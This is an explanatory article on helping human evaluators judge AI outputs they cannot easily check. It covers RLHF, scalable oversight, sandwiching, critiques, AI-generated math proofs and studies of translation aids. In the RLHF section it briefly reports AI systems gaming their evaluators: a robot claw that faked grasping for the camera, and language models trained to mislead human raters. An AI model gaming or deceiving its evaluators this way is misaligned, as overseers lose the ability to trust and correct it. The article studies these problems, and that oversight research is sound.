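# Helping human evaluators judge AI outputs they cannot easily verify

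## What is assisted evaluation, and why is it needed?

Assisted evaluation means helping a person, the evaluator, judge the output of an AI system. Supporting context is anything shown with the output to help the evaluator, from a dictionary entry to another AI's opinion. This help is needed because developers rely on human judgements to train AI systems and measure how well they work, but often have to ask people who cannot tell a good output from a bad one unaided.

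An English speaker who knows no Spanish might be asked to choose the better of two machine translations of "She was very embarrassed at the meeting". The first is *Estaba muy avergonzada en la reunión*, and the second is *Estaba muy embarazada en la reunión*. Without other information, the evaluator will probably choose the second because *embarazada* looks like "embarrassed", but it means "pregnant".

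In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) put freelancers in much the same position by asking them which of two sentences was the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, an artificial language. The sentences were identical except that one used *klaku* and the other used *krixa*.

### How a rating trains an AI

A wrong choice between two translations does more damage than one bad sentence, because developers train AI systems on such choices. The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and in outline it runs like this:

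1. The AI produces two outputs for the same request, and an evaluator picks the better one.
2. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives any output a score. The further one output scores above another, the likelier it is that an evaluator would prefer it.
3. Developers adjust the AI so that its outputs score higher.

From then on, the reward model replaces the evaluator and repeats the evaluator's mistakes, because nothing in the procedure distinguishes answers that are right from answers that only looked right to the evaluator. If evaluators keep preferring *embarazada*, the reward model will give high scores to sentences full of English-looking words, and training will push the AI to write more of them.

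The early experiments used video clips of simulated robots. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), evaluators were told to watch two clips and "select the one in which better things happen". *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a task of this kind in which a robot claw had to grasp an object. Evaluators watched from a single camera, and the robot learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping and earned approval. The researchers fixed this without changing the training method, by adding visual cues that helped evaluators judge depth.

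The same thing can happen with text. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues warned in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that a model whose evaluators do not check carefully might learn to give answers that look good but exploit human biases. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that evaluators' error rate on programming tasks rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after the model was trained on human feedback.

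### What the evaluator lacks

The English speaker in the Spanish example lacks the knowledge to judge the two sentences, and another hour with them would not supply it. Even an evaluator with some knowledge may not know enough. At WMT 2019, an evaluation of machine translation systems, crowd workers supplied about two thirds of the human judgements, and some systems were rated as good as human translators or better. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) questions that result, partly because of earlier evidence that crowd workers accept subtle translation errors more readily than professional translators do.

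Other evaluators know enough to judge an output but don't have time to check it. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) deliberately created this shortage by giving people five minutes to answer multiple-choice questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Without help, people got 48.6% right, compared with a published estimate of 93.5% for readers without that time limit. Judging a summary of a novel presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) mentions that people find it much easier to judge a summary of a whole book when they have summaries of its chapters.

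Sometimes even an evaluator with enough knowledge and time cannot reach the answer, because people have not agreed on what would count as one. Two bilingual readers may understand every word of a translated poem and still disagree about whether it should have kept the rhyme. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) give more consequential examples in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, such as whether a model's behaviour accords with human values or what an AI's actions will lead to in the long run. A rule for deciding can help in such cases. The 2017 robot experiments had one for comparing two clips of a simulated hopping robot. Movement to the right came first, and height mattered only if the clips were roughly tied. Evaluators who follow such a rule will mostly agree with one another, but their agreement does not show that the rule is a good one.

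### What can stand beside the output

The table orders aids by how much of the judging they leave to the evaluator, from most to least.

| Aid | In the Spanish example | What the evaluator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reference material | A Spanish dictionary, or a guide to what makes a good translation | Find the relevant part, apply it, decide |
| Retrieved evidence | The dictionary entry for *embarazada*, with its source | Work out what the entry implies for the sentence |
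| Another view of the output | A back-translation into English: "She was very pregnant at the meeting" | Compare it with the original and notice the difference |
| Critique | "*Embarazada* means pregnant, so this version changes the meaning" | Check the claim and decide how much it matters |
| Verdict with confidence | "The version with *avergonzada* is better (95% sure)" | Accept or overrule |

A back-translation is a translation turned back into the source language, so that someone who reads only that language can compare it with the original. A critique is a statement, usually from a model, that points out a flaw. The verdict is the assisting AI's own judgement of whether the output is right. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, fits less neatly into the order because the evaluator gets plenty of ready-made reasoning for both sides but must still choose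 between them.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built a version of this scale for fact-checking. Their assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned from them, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers could show some evaluators all of these parts and others only some, and so find out which parts helped. They describe verdicts and confidence scores as more "leading" than search results and quotations. Evidence-only assistance gives evaluators sources and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict from the AI.

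Each step down the table saves the evaluator some effort but adds an AI judgement that could be wrong. This is worthwhile only if checking the aid is easier than judging the output from scratch. Saunders and colleagues state this assumption and give the example of a bug in a computer program, which is easier to confirm than to find. The assumption holds for the Spanish critique if the evaluator can look up *embarazada*. Without a dictionary, the evaluator can only choose whether to believe the critique, as with a verdict.

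### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

The difficulty grows as AI systems improve, because more of their outputs will be too hard for a given evaluator to check. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that keep human supervision reliable as AI surpasses its supervisors. Bowman and colleagues count the labels, reward signals and critiques that developers use to steer a model as supervision, and they want methods that keep working even if a model is trying to mislead its supervisors. Google DeepMind prefers the term "amplified oversight" because, as Jain and colleagues note, "scalable" can also mean covering a very large number of outputs.

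Such methods are hard to test because if an AI knows more than everyone, nobody can say whether its supervisors judged it correctly. Sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by using a task on which the model is more capable than its supervisors but less capable than some other people. In the Spanish case, English speakers who don't know Spanish would supervise the translation model using whatever aids they liked, and bilingual translators would then grade the result. Until then, the supervisors may not get help from the translators or consult anything the translators have written, because supervisors of a model more capable than all human experts would have no one to ask.

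When the non-experts believe they have succeeded, the experts check. If the non-experts have failed, the researchers change the method and start again. The eventual aim is a method that works on the first attempt without the experts' check. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) defines the measure of success as the gap between how well the model serves its user's intentions under non-expert supervision and how well it does so under expert supervision.

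Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment on a relaxed version of this plan, using existing answer keys instead of live experts. People who could question a chatbot did better than both the chatbot alone and people without help.

### How researchers test an aid

An answer key of that sort consists of gold labels, the answers that researchers treat as correct when they score evaluators. These labels usually come from experts or from a mechanical check, such as running a program to see whether it works. Gold labels contain mistakes too, so an evaluator can give the right answer and be marked wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) required label accuracy of at least 90% for its datasets, which is sensible but still allows up to 10% of the labels to be wrong.

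Researchers can then compare the assisted evaluator with an unassisted one, with the AI answering alone, and with a person who always defers to the AI. The last comparison is easily forgotten, but without it an aid can look useful even if evaluators are accepting the AI's answers without judging them.

Suppose the AI answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and gets 75 right. An evaluator who always agrees with it also scores 75 but catches none of its 25 errors. If the same person would have scored 55 alone, the aid appears to have added 20 points. Another evaluator might uphold 60 of the AI's 75 correct answers and overturn 15 of its 25 wrong ones. This evaluator also scores 75, but gives the developers 15 valid corrections, mixed in with 15 false alarms.

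To keep such cases apart, Shi and colleagues report two accuracies for the evaluators: *q*₁ on the questions the AI gets right and *q*₀ on the questions it gets wrong. If the AI is right on a share *p* of the questions, the evaluator's total accuracy is

*p* × *q*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *q*₀.

This exceeds *p*, the score for pure deference, only when (1 − *p*) × *q*₀ is larger than *p* × (1 − *q*₁), which means the evaluator catches more errors than he or she introduces. If the AI is right 75% of the time, an evaluator who wrongly rejects a tenth of its correct answers must catch more than 30% of its errors to score higher than pure deference. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same evaluator would score lower than pure deference even after catching every error.

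In practice, people who question a chatbot can do worse than if they had simply accepted its answers. In one of their studies, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. People answered alone, then questioned a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and answered again. The chatbot's direct answers were right on three of every four questions. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying those answers. They also had help with some of their corrections. In 72 conversations, the person reached the right answer although the chatbot's direct answer was wrong, and in 20 of these the chatbot itself had argued for the right answer when questioned.

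Over-reliance is following the assistant when it is wrong, and under-reliance is failing to use it when it is right. Studies measure these differently. Jain and colleagues treat it as over-reliance if assisted evaluators do significantly worse than unassisted ones on items where the AI's verdict is wrong. They measure under-reliance as how often evaluators err when the verdict is right, including evaluators who never saw it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court rulings against people who did not respond to a lawsuit, instead counts individual cases in which assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted reviewers got right. These methods measure slightly different things, so a rate from one study should not be compared directly with a count from the other.

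Whichever measure they use, researchers need to report results separately for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong, because the total can hide where people improved. Xu and colleagues showed people an AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%, a lead of less than one question on a test set of 122. They gained 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. So people mostly adopted the AI's good answers and did not get much better at spotting its bad ones.

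Shi and colleagues tried a similar aid with up to three candidate answers in random order. Total accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but this masked a fall from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that the AI answered wrongly when it worked alone. They caution that their comparison doesn't establish that the aid caused the difference, but a fall that large is hard to dismiss.

The hope behind all these aids is complementarity, in which a human and an AI together do better than either does alone. This requires them to make different mistakes. In the same study, the AI alone scored 65.3%, and the most common answer among three unassisted people was right on a further 12.7% of questions, all of which the AI got wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%, but people usually don't know. Recchia and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis of 106 experiments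 published between 2020 and 2023, in which human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, but adding a person typically made the result worse when the AI was more accurate.

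## Why are some outputs easier to judge than others?

People who are worse than an AI at answering a question can still be useful if they are good enough at checking its answers. Someone who has given up on a Sudoku can still check whether any number repeats in a row, column or box of a finished grid. Much of the case for assisted evaluation depends on how many AI outputs are likewise easier to check than to produce.

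### Is checking easier than producing?

The mathematician John Cook gives an extreme example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024). If he multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers, recovering them from the product is practically impossible, but a computer can confirm the right pair in a split second.

Saunders and colleagues support their case for critiques with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they need. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and co-NP contains those for which every "no" answer has one. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem quickly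 can check an answer by solving it again. Nobody has proved that NP is larger than P, but most computer scientists believe it is, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find.

In the analogy, the human is a computer limited to polynomial time and the AI has no limit. The problems that the human can train the AI to solve then depend on what the human has to do.

| What the human does | Problems within reach, by analogy |
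|---|---|
| Solves problems for the AI to imitate | P |
| Judges the AI's solutions, as in RLHF | NP and co-NP |
| Judges critiques of the solutions | The next level up, where a solution passes if no valid critique of it exists |
| Judges longer debates | One level higher for each extra step, up to PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory |

Judging a critique asks less of the human than judging the whole solution, yet it reaches harder problems, because the AI does the searching.

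The analogy is loose, though, because human evaluators can get tired or be misled by a fluent argument, unlike a computer running a checking procedure. A check that takes polynomial time could still take a person a month. An evaluator without a dictionary will also miss a mistranslation of *embarazada*, whatever the problem's complexity class.

Saunders and colleagues expect the advantage of checking an answer over producing one to vary from task to task. One of their examples is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. The only way to check a file's hash is to compute it again, so checking saves no work. Finding a file that produces a given hash is extremely hard, but checking a proposed file only requires hashing it once.

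The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), describes the same variation in everyday tasks. Engineers need years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and testing a diet of only bison and broccoli takes years, even though someone can propose it in a moment.

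The Instagram example is weaker than it looks. A layperson can check the site quickly because they check only what they can see. They can tell that the photos load, but not whether the site leaks passwords.

Wei also points out that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition maths problem, and with a thorough set of tests, they can check someone else's code without reading it line by line. A list of famous Dutch footballers helps less with the question "Name a Dutch soccer player", because a correct answer may not be on the list. Someone builds this supporting context once, and evaluators then use it on many outputs.

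Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The ideal task has a solution that everyone agrees is good, and a check that takes seconds, works on many solutions at once, closely tracks their quality and can rank them. If Wei is right, AI will improve fastest on the tasks that least need human evaluators, and people will still have to judge outputs such as essays and diets. As evidence, he says that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But researchers choose benchmarks partly because they are easy to verify, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison.

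### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, objects that the intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from a biased set of examples. NP consists of problems whose answers are easy to check, so it is weak evidence about problems in general. His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Anyone can write one, since a single line that prints "hello" will do, but no general method can determine whether any given program halts.

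Defenders of the claim reply that evaluators don't have to accept arbitrary programs. If it isn't clear whether a program halts, they can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. They can also ask for evidence. It is easy to multiply two large primes and hard to verify that a huge number is the product of exactly two primes, but verifying it becomes easy if whoever multiplied them also supplies the factors.

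Sending unclear outputs back does little to protect against an AI whose training has favoured outputs that look clear but aren't. The defenders propose using a second AI to find problems, since a bug is easier to confirm than to find. Jan Leike, who co-authored the critique experiments, argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people could not reliably evaluate an entire code base written by a language model, but could much more easily judge possible bugs that another model pointed out. However, confirming and fixing the reported bugs does not show that none remain.

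The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2017 robot experiments, believes that verifying solutions is generally easy, which would make it safe to delegate work in a very general sense. The other side replies that the claim was only that verifying a solution is easier than producing one. A refrigerator may have flaws that its buyer cannot see, but noticing them is still easier than building a better refrigerator.

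For an evaluator, how hard an output is to check matters more than whether checking it is easier than producing it. If a report took 100 hours to write and takes ten to check, checking is ten times easier than writing, but someone with five minutes still can't do it. The comparison is also somewhat less useful when an AI wrote the report in one minute. Wentworth seems right that nothing guarantees an easy check, and his critics seem right that evaluators can often ask for outputs and evidence that make one possible.

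### What makes an output easy to check

Saunders and colleagues built several artificial tasks for which critiques would be easy to check. In one, the AI alphabetizes a list of words, and a critique names two neighbouring words in the wrong order or a word that is missing or extra. In another, the AI sets variables to true or false so that every condition in a long list holds. A critique names one condition that fails, and the evaluator only has to check the few variables in that condition.

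In both tasks, an evaluator can check the output one part at a time and reject the whole if any part fails. The evidence needed for each check is on the page, and nobody disputes what alphabetical order is. Many of the outputs that people most want to judge lack at least one of these features.

A summary can omit the most important fact even if every sentence in it is true. Checking each sentence won't reveal the omission, because the missing fact appears only in the source. When Saunders and colleagues asked people to highlight text supporting their critiques, people had to highlight the answer for an inaccurate statement but the source for a missing point. Most critiques by the researchers' model were about missing information. An evaluator can easily confirm such a critique if it identifies the relevant part of the source, but still has to decide whether the missing point belonged in the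 summary.

Outputs are harder to judge when the evidence of a problem is spread thinly over many of them. Suppose an AI that screens job applications recommends 52% of men and 48% of equally qualified women. Each recommendation may look reasonable, and no single one shows that the AI treats men and women differently. A researcher would need about 2,400 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An evaluator who reads ten applications carefully will learn almost nothing about the difference.

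**Long plans.** Judging a 50-step plan takes more than checking each step, because steps that are sensible separately can still conflict. There are 1,225 pairs of steps to compare, and some conflicts may involve three or more steps. Evaluators also can't observe the plan's results before someone carries it out. The diet in Wei's example has only one step but is still hard to judge for this reason.

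### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

A mathematical proof is very well suited to evaluation because it proceeds in steps, one invalid step can be enough to reject it, and mathematicians agree on what makes a step valid. Even so, experts have struggled to judge the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems, and they form 372 families of related results.

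Many of the results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Writing one can take enormous effort. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an 18-page proof that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that also had to be written in Lean. But if Lean accepts the proof, the reader only needs to check that the formal statement of the theorem, including its definitions and assumptions, matches the claim in the manuscript.

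This last check is much shorter, but it takes expertise. For example, Lean's main mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a careless formal statement can be true for reasons unrelated to the intended theorem.

The written argument may not match the Lean proof either. In September, OpenAI had supplied a Lean proof with a separate result, its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but the Lean proof does not show that the paper's argument is correct.

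OpenAI provided Lean proofs for every result in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August. In the October release, only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). For the rest, readers have to follow the argument themselves, and OpenAI has warned that some of these results could contain errors.

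Errors appeared within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also affected the other two, and that it revised 14 more. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that its own audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Once someone had found the wrong sign, readers could see that the argument failed without finishing it.

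Finding the next such error could take a long time. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field of number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not make sense of a paper on one of his favourite problems. The same writer asked ChatGPT about the release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". Readers cannot check the quoted verdict because it doesn't identify a faulty step.

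Lean also cannot determine whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science notes. Mathematicians agree on what makes a proof valid but not on what makes a theorem important, so they will have to rely on judgement to assess importance.

Even with these problems, mathematics is a favourable case, because a theorem is usually far shorter than its proof. Software is often less favourable, because a formal description of everything a program should do, including how it should resist attack, can take as much work to write as the program itself. The evaluator then gains little from having a computer do the rest of the checking.

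### Reported flaws and silence

A pointer to a possible flaw is useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose a summary makes 20 claims, one of which is false, and the evaluator has time to check five. Checking five at random gives a 25% chance of finding the false one. If a critic points to the false claim, the evaluator can find it with one check. If the critic points to a true claim, the evaluator has four checks left for the other 19 claims, and the chance falls only to 21%. Following the pointer helps as long as it is right more than one time in 20, which is how often a random guess would be right.

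This assumes that the evaluator checks the pointer and keeps looking if it is wrong, because an evaluator who trusts a wrong pointer will reject a true claim and miss the false one. It also assumes that the flaw is one of the 20 claims. If the flaw is an omission, neither random checks nor a pointer to a sentence will reveal it.

Random checks become less useful as AI improves. If five of the summary's 20 claims were false, checking five at random would find at least one false claim 81% of the time. If only one were false, five checks would usually miss it, and the evaluator may conclude that the summary is fine.

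It is harder to know what to make of a critic that reports no flaw. In a second illustration, 30% of outputs are flawed, and a critic finds 80% of the flawed ones without ever raising a false alarm. Out of 1,000 outputs:

- 300 are flawed, and the critic reports 240 of them.
- The critic says nothing about the other 60 flawed outputs or the 700 sound ones.
- Of the 760 outputs that the critic passes, 60 are flawed, which is about 8%.

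So the critic's silence is informative, since it lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to 8%. The evaluator can confirm each of the 240 reported flaws by looking at it, but to find the 60 remaining flawed outputs, someone would have to examine all 760 outputs the critic didn't flag, without its help.

The 8% also depends on the critic's success rate, which evaluators have to trust because they cannot work it out from a single output. If the critic found only 40% of the flawed outputs, about 20% of those it passed would be flawed. Developers can estimate the rate by planting known flaws and counting how many the critic reports, but planted flaws may be easier to find than those an AI produces itself. A critic may also detect a flaw but not report it because it cannot explain what is wrong. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure this gap between detecting flaws and explaining them.

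### Explanations that let people verify

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly argues that an AI's explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Describing how the AI reached its answer is not enough. If an AI solves a maze and draws the path, anyone can check that the path leads out. But if an AI predicts that a borrower will default and lists the factors it considered, a bank clerk still cannot confirm the prediction, because no one knows yet whether the borrower will default.

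Fok and Weld propose this to explain the inconsistent results of earlier experiments, in many of which the explanations did not help people verify anything. It also fits the disappointing average result of the meta-analysis of 106 human-AI experiments. This support is modest because reviewing past studies cannot establish that verifiability made the difference. A maze differs from a loan application in many other ways. Fok and Weld also think most tasks do not allow easy verification however good the explanation is, so their theory gives limited reason to expect explanations to help.

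They also distinguish two ways to judge whether someone relied on an AI appropriately. Accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake when judged by the outcome, but it can be the right decision when judged by the strategy, if relying on the AI was the better choice given what the person knew. In the second illustration, an evaluator who accepts an output after the critic reports nothing may be following a sensible strategy, but will still be wrong about 8% of the time.

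An aid can also make verification quicker without helping people find more flaws. Saunders and colleagues added supporting quotations to their model's critiques, with buttons that scrolled to the right place in the text. This saved people a little under a minute but did not increase the number of flaws they found. Highlighting the wording shared by the critique and the text saved almost as much time.

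## How can people judge a translation into a language they cannot read?

To judge a Spanish translation, an English speaker who reads no Spanish needs either a translation back into English or an opinion from a person or machine that can read Spanish.

### Five aids for one translation

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, studied such aids by having an AI plant errors in translations of English texts about COVID-19. In one altered Spanish translation, "mandatory real-name registration for public transit cards" became *registro obligatorio con el nombre real y la dirección para tarjetas de transporte público*. The added words *y la dirección* mean "and the address", so a Spanish reader would wrongly believe that people also had to register their address.

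| Aid | How it works | What the English speaker might see |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | A machine translates the Spanish into English | "mandatory registration with real name and address for public transport cards" |
| Question table | An AI answers questions from the original and again from the back-translation | "What is mandatory for public transit cards?" Original: "Real-name registration". Back-translation: "Registration with real name and address" |
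| Highlighted error spans | A model marks suspicious words in the Spanish | *y la dirección*, in the colour for a major error |
| Written explanation | An AI compares the two texts and describes the quality of the translation | "The translation adds a requirement to register an address" |
| Quality-estimation score | A model scores the translation without a correct version to compare it with | 0.08, on a scale from −1 to 1 |

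The question and answers in the second row come from the AskQE paper, and the other rows are illustrations.

The back-translation and the question table let the English speaker notice the address without being told that anything is wrong. Quotations without a verdict work similarly in fact-checking. The highlights mark the right words, but someone who doesn't know what *dirección* means still can't tell what the problem is or whether it matters. The explanation identifies the problem, but the English speaker has to trust that the AI is right. The score doesn't show where to look, and the English speaker can't interpret 0.08 until someone decides which scores are good enough.

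### How AskQE works

AskQE, the method behind the question table, has six steps:

1. An AI lists the separate facts in the English sentence.
2. A smaller model checks these facts against the sentence and discards any that contradict it. On average, about 3.1 of 3.6 facts remain.
3. Another AI writes questions, using the sentence and the remaining facts.
4. Google Translate turns the Spanish translation back into English.
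5. The AI that wrote the questions answers each of them twice, once from the original sentence and once from the back-translation.
6. A program compares the two answers. If they differ, the translation may contain an error.

People can look at the answers in a table, or the program can turn them into a score. If there are *N* questions, and *D* measures how similar the two answers to a question are, the score is

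(*D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ₙ) / *N*.

F1 is one measure of similarity. It combines the proportion of the first answer's words that appear in the second with the proportion of the second answer's words that appear in the first. In the example, all three words of "real name registration" appear in "registration with real name and address", but only three of the longer answer's six words appear in the shorter one. The proportions are 1 and 0.5, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. AskQE's other question was whether real-name registration was mandatory, and both answers were "Yes", which scores 1. The translation's average score is therefore about 0.83, which is quite high given that it adds a legal requirement that is not in the original.

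This happens because AskQE generates its questions from the English original. The original doesn't mention an address, so none of the questions are about one, and the error came up only because one question was broad enough for the answer to include it. In tests on planted errors, translations with harmful additions had an average F1 of 0.809, almost the same as the 0.816 for translations with a harmless synonym in place of one word. AskQE was better at detecting omissions, which averaged 0.746, and much better at detecting reversed meanings, which averaged 0.475.

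Ki and colleagues also tested AskQE on biomedical translations in which professional translators had marked the errors. The best version's scores correlated only weakly with the professionals' judgements, with a Kendall's tau of 0.265, though the other automatic measures tested did worse. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.265 means that AskQE and the professionals ranked about 63% of pairs of translations in the same order.

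The researchers then simulated a user who accepts or rejects each translation based on its score. AskQE's decisions matched the professionals' 75.8% of the time, again the best result in the comparison. But a cruder rule, which rejected a translation only if about five pairs of answers differed, matched theirs 74.2% of the time. The average translation had only 3.4 questions, so this rule must have accepted nearly every translation.

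Other figures in the paper suggest that AskQE had the same problem. The test set contained 2,126 major errors and 141 critical ones. The translations on which AskQE and the professionals disagreed contained 2,102 major errors and 138 critical ones. In the simulation, the professionals rejected any translation with a major or critical error. If both counts cover the same translations, AskQE accepted nearly all the translations it should have rejected. A person who reads the answers might do much better than a cut-off applied to their average score, but only an experiment with people can show this.

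### How back-translation goes wrong

Back-translation can hide an error. Suppose an author writes "She was very embarrassed at the meeting," and the translation says *Estaba muy embarazada en la reunión*, which means "She was very pregnant at the meeting." The system that translates it back may still produce "embarrassed" because that word is more likely in this sentence, and the author would then see nothing wrong.

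Back-translation can also make a good translation look bad. *Estaba muy avergonzada en la reunión* is correct, but *estaba* can mean either "she was" or "I was". If the author wrote "she" and the back-translation reads "I was very embarrassed at the meeting", the author may reject a translation that any Spanish reader would have understood from context.

Some faults can't appear in a back-translation. Spanish has a familiar and a polite word for "you", *tú* and *usted*, but English has only one. If a Spanish letter addresses a judge as *tú*, the English back-translation will just say "you", and its reader won't see that the letter is impolite.

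Ki and colleagues expected back-translation to raise false alarms rather than hide serious errors. To check, they asked GPT-4 whether each critical error they had planted was still recognisable in the back-translation. In Spanish, GPT-4 judged 90% of harmful additions recognisable, and 87% of omissions and reversed meanings. The lowest figure was 83%, for omissions in Tagalog. If GPT-4 judged correctly, back-translation hid about one in eight of the critical Spanish errors. The question table has the same weakness, because its second set of answers comes from the back-translation.

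The problem may be worse in everyday use. In this test, one AI planted the errors and a different system translated them back. Most people would use the same system in both directions, and a system that wrongly translates "embarrassed" as *embarazada* ("pregnant") may also translate *embarazada* back as "embarrassed", which would hide the error from the English reader. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) points out that a back-translation mixes the errors of both steps, so its reader can't tell which step an error came from.

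### Testing four aids on English speakers

In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), the same three researchers, Ki, Duh and Carpuat, tested four of these aids on 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish. Each person read 20 pieces of COVID-19 guidance in English, along with Spanish translations, and imagined passing them on to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. They decided whether each translation was safe to share or needed a bilingual person to review it first, then decided again after seeing an aid. Each person saw only one of the four types of aid.

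Five bilingual annotators judged ten of the translations safe and ten unsafe. The researchers excluded one participant who failed both attention checks, which left 360 decisions for each aid.

| Aid | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Written explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
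| Highlighted error spans | 59.3% | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |

The improvement was statistically significant for every aid except the highlights. The paper's text gives relative gains of 16.1% for the question table, 18.7% for back-translation and 9.31% for explanations. The average gain across all four aids, given as 8.32%, looks too low beside these figures because it is in percentage points. Back-translation, for example, raised accuracy by 11.3 points, which is 18.7% of the original 60.3%.

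Over-reliance here is the share of all decisions that people changed from right to wrong after seeing the aid. Under-reliance means sticking with a wrong decision. These definitions don't fit back-translations well, because a back-translation doesn't recommend anything that a person could follow or ignore. Someone who approves a bad translation because the back-translation didn't show the error counts as under-relying on it, even though they may have read it carefully and believed it.

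The problem with explanations was that they led people to abandon right decisions. People who read explanations abandoned 48 right decisions, compared with 26 for those who saw back-translations and 28 for those who saw question tables. They corrected 69 wrong decisions, about the same as the other two groups, which corrected 68 each. The explanations persuaded people whether or not they improved the decision, and people who knew no Spanish had little way to tell which ones to believe.

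People still liked the explanations, rating them 4.39 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, the same as back-translations and question tables. One participant wrote, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." Highlights got the lowest ratings and took the most mental effort. One person called them useless because they didn't show what the highlighted words meant.

The case for choosing a question table over a plain back-translation is still weak. Ki and colleagues conclude that the question table was the most effective aid because the people who used it had the highest accuracy, but those people were already more accurate than the other groups before they saw it. Back-translation improved accuracy by slightly more, and the difference between the two groups' final accuracy was not statistically significant. A question table also takes more work to produce and already contains a back-translation.

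The experiment also had no group that decided twice without an aid. Some people may have corrected themselves just because they looked at a translation again, so part of each gain may not be due to the aid. This matters most for the highlights, where the gain was only 5.4 points.

### Good translations and bad ones

Before they saw any aid, people approved 73.3% of the safe translations but rejected only 50.9% of the unsafe ones. With a question table, they approved 84.8% of the safe translations and rejected 68.7% of the unsafe ones. They still approved nearly a third of the translations that the bilingual annotators had thought unsafe, compared with 38% when they used back-translations.

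The group that used explanations became much better at rejecting unsafe translations, but slightly worse at approving safe ones. This would be expected if the explanations included too many criticisms. A criticism of an unusual but acceptable word may sound as serious as a report of a missing "not".

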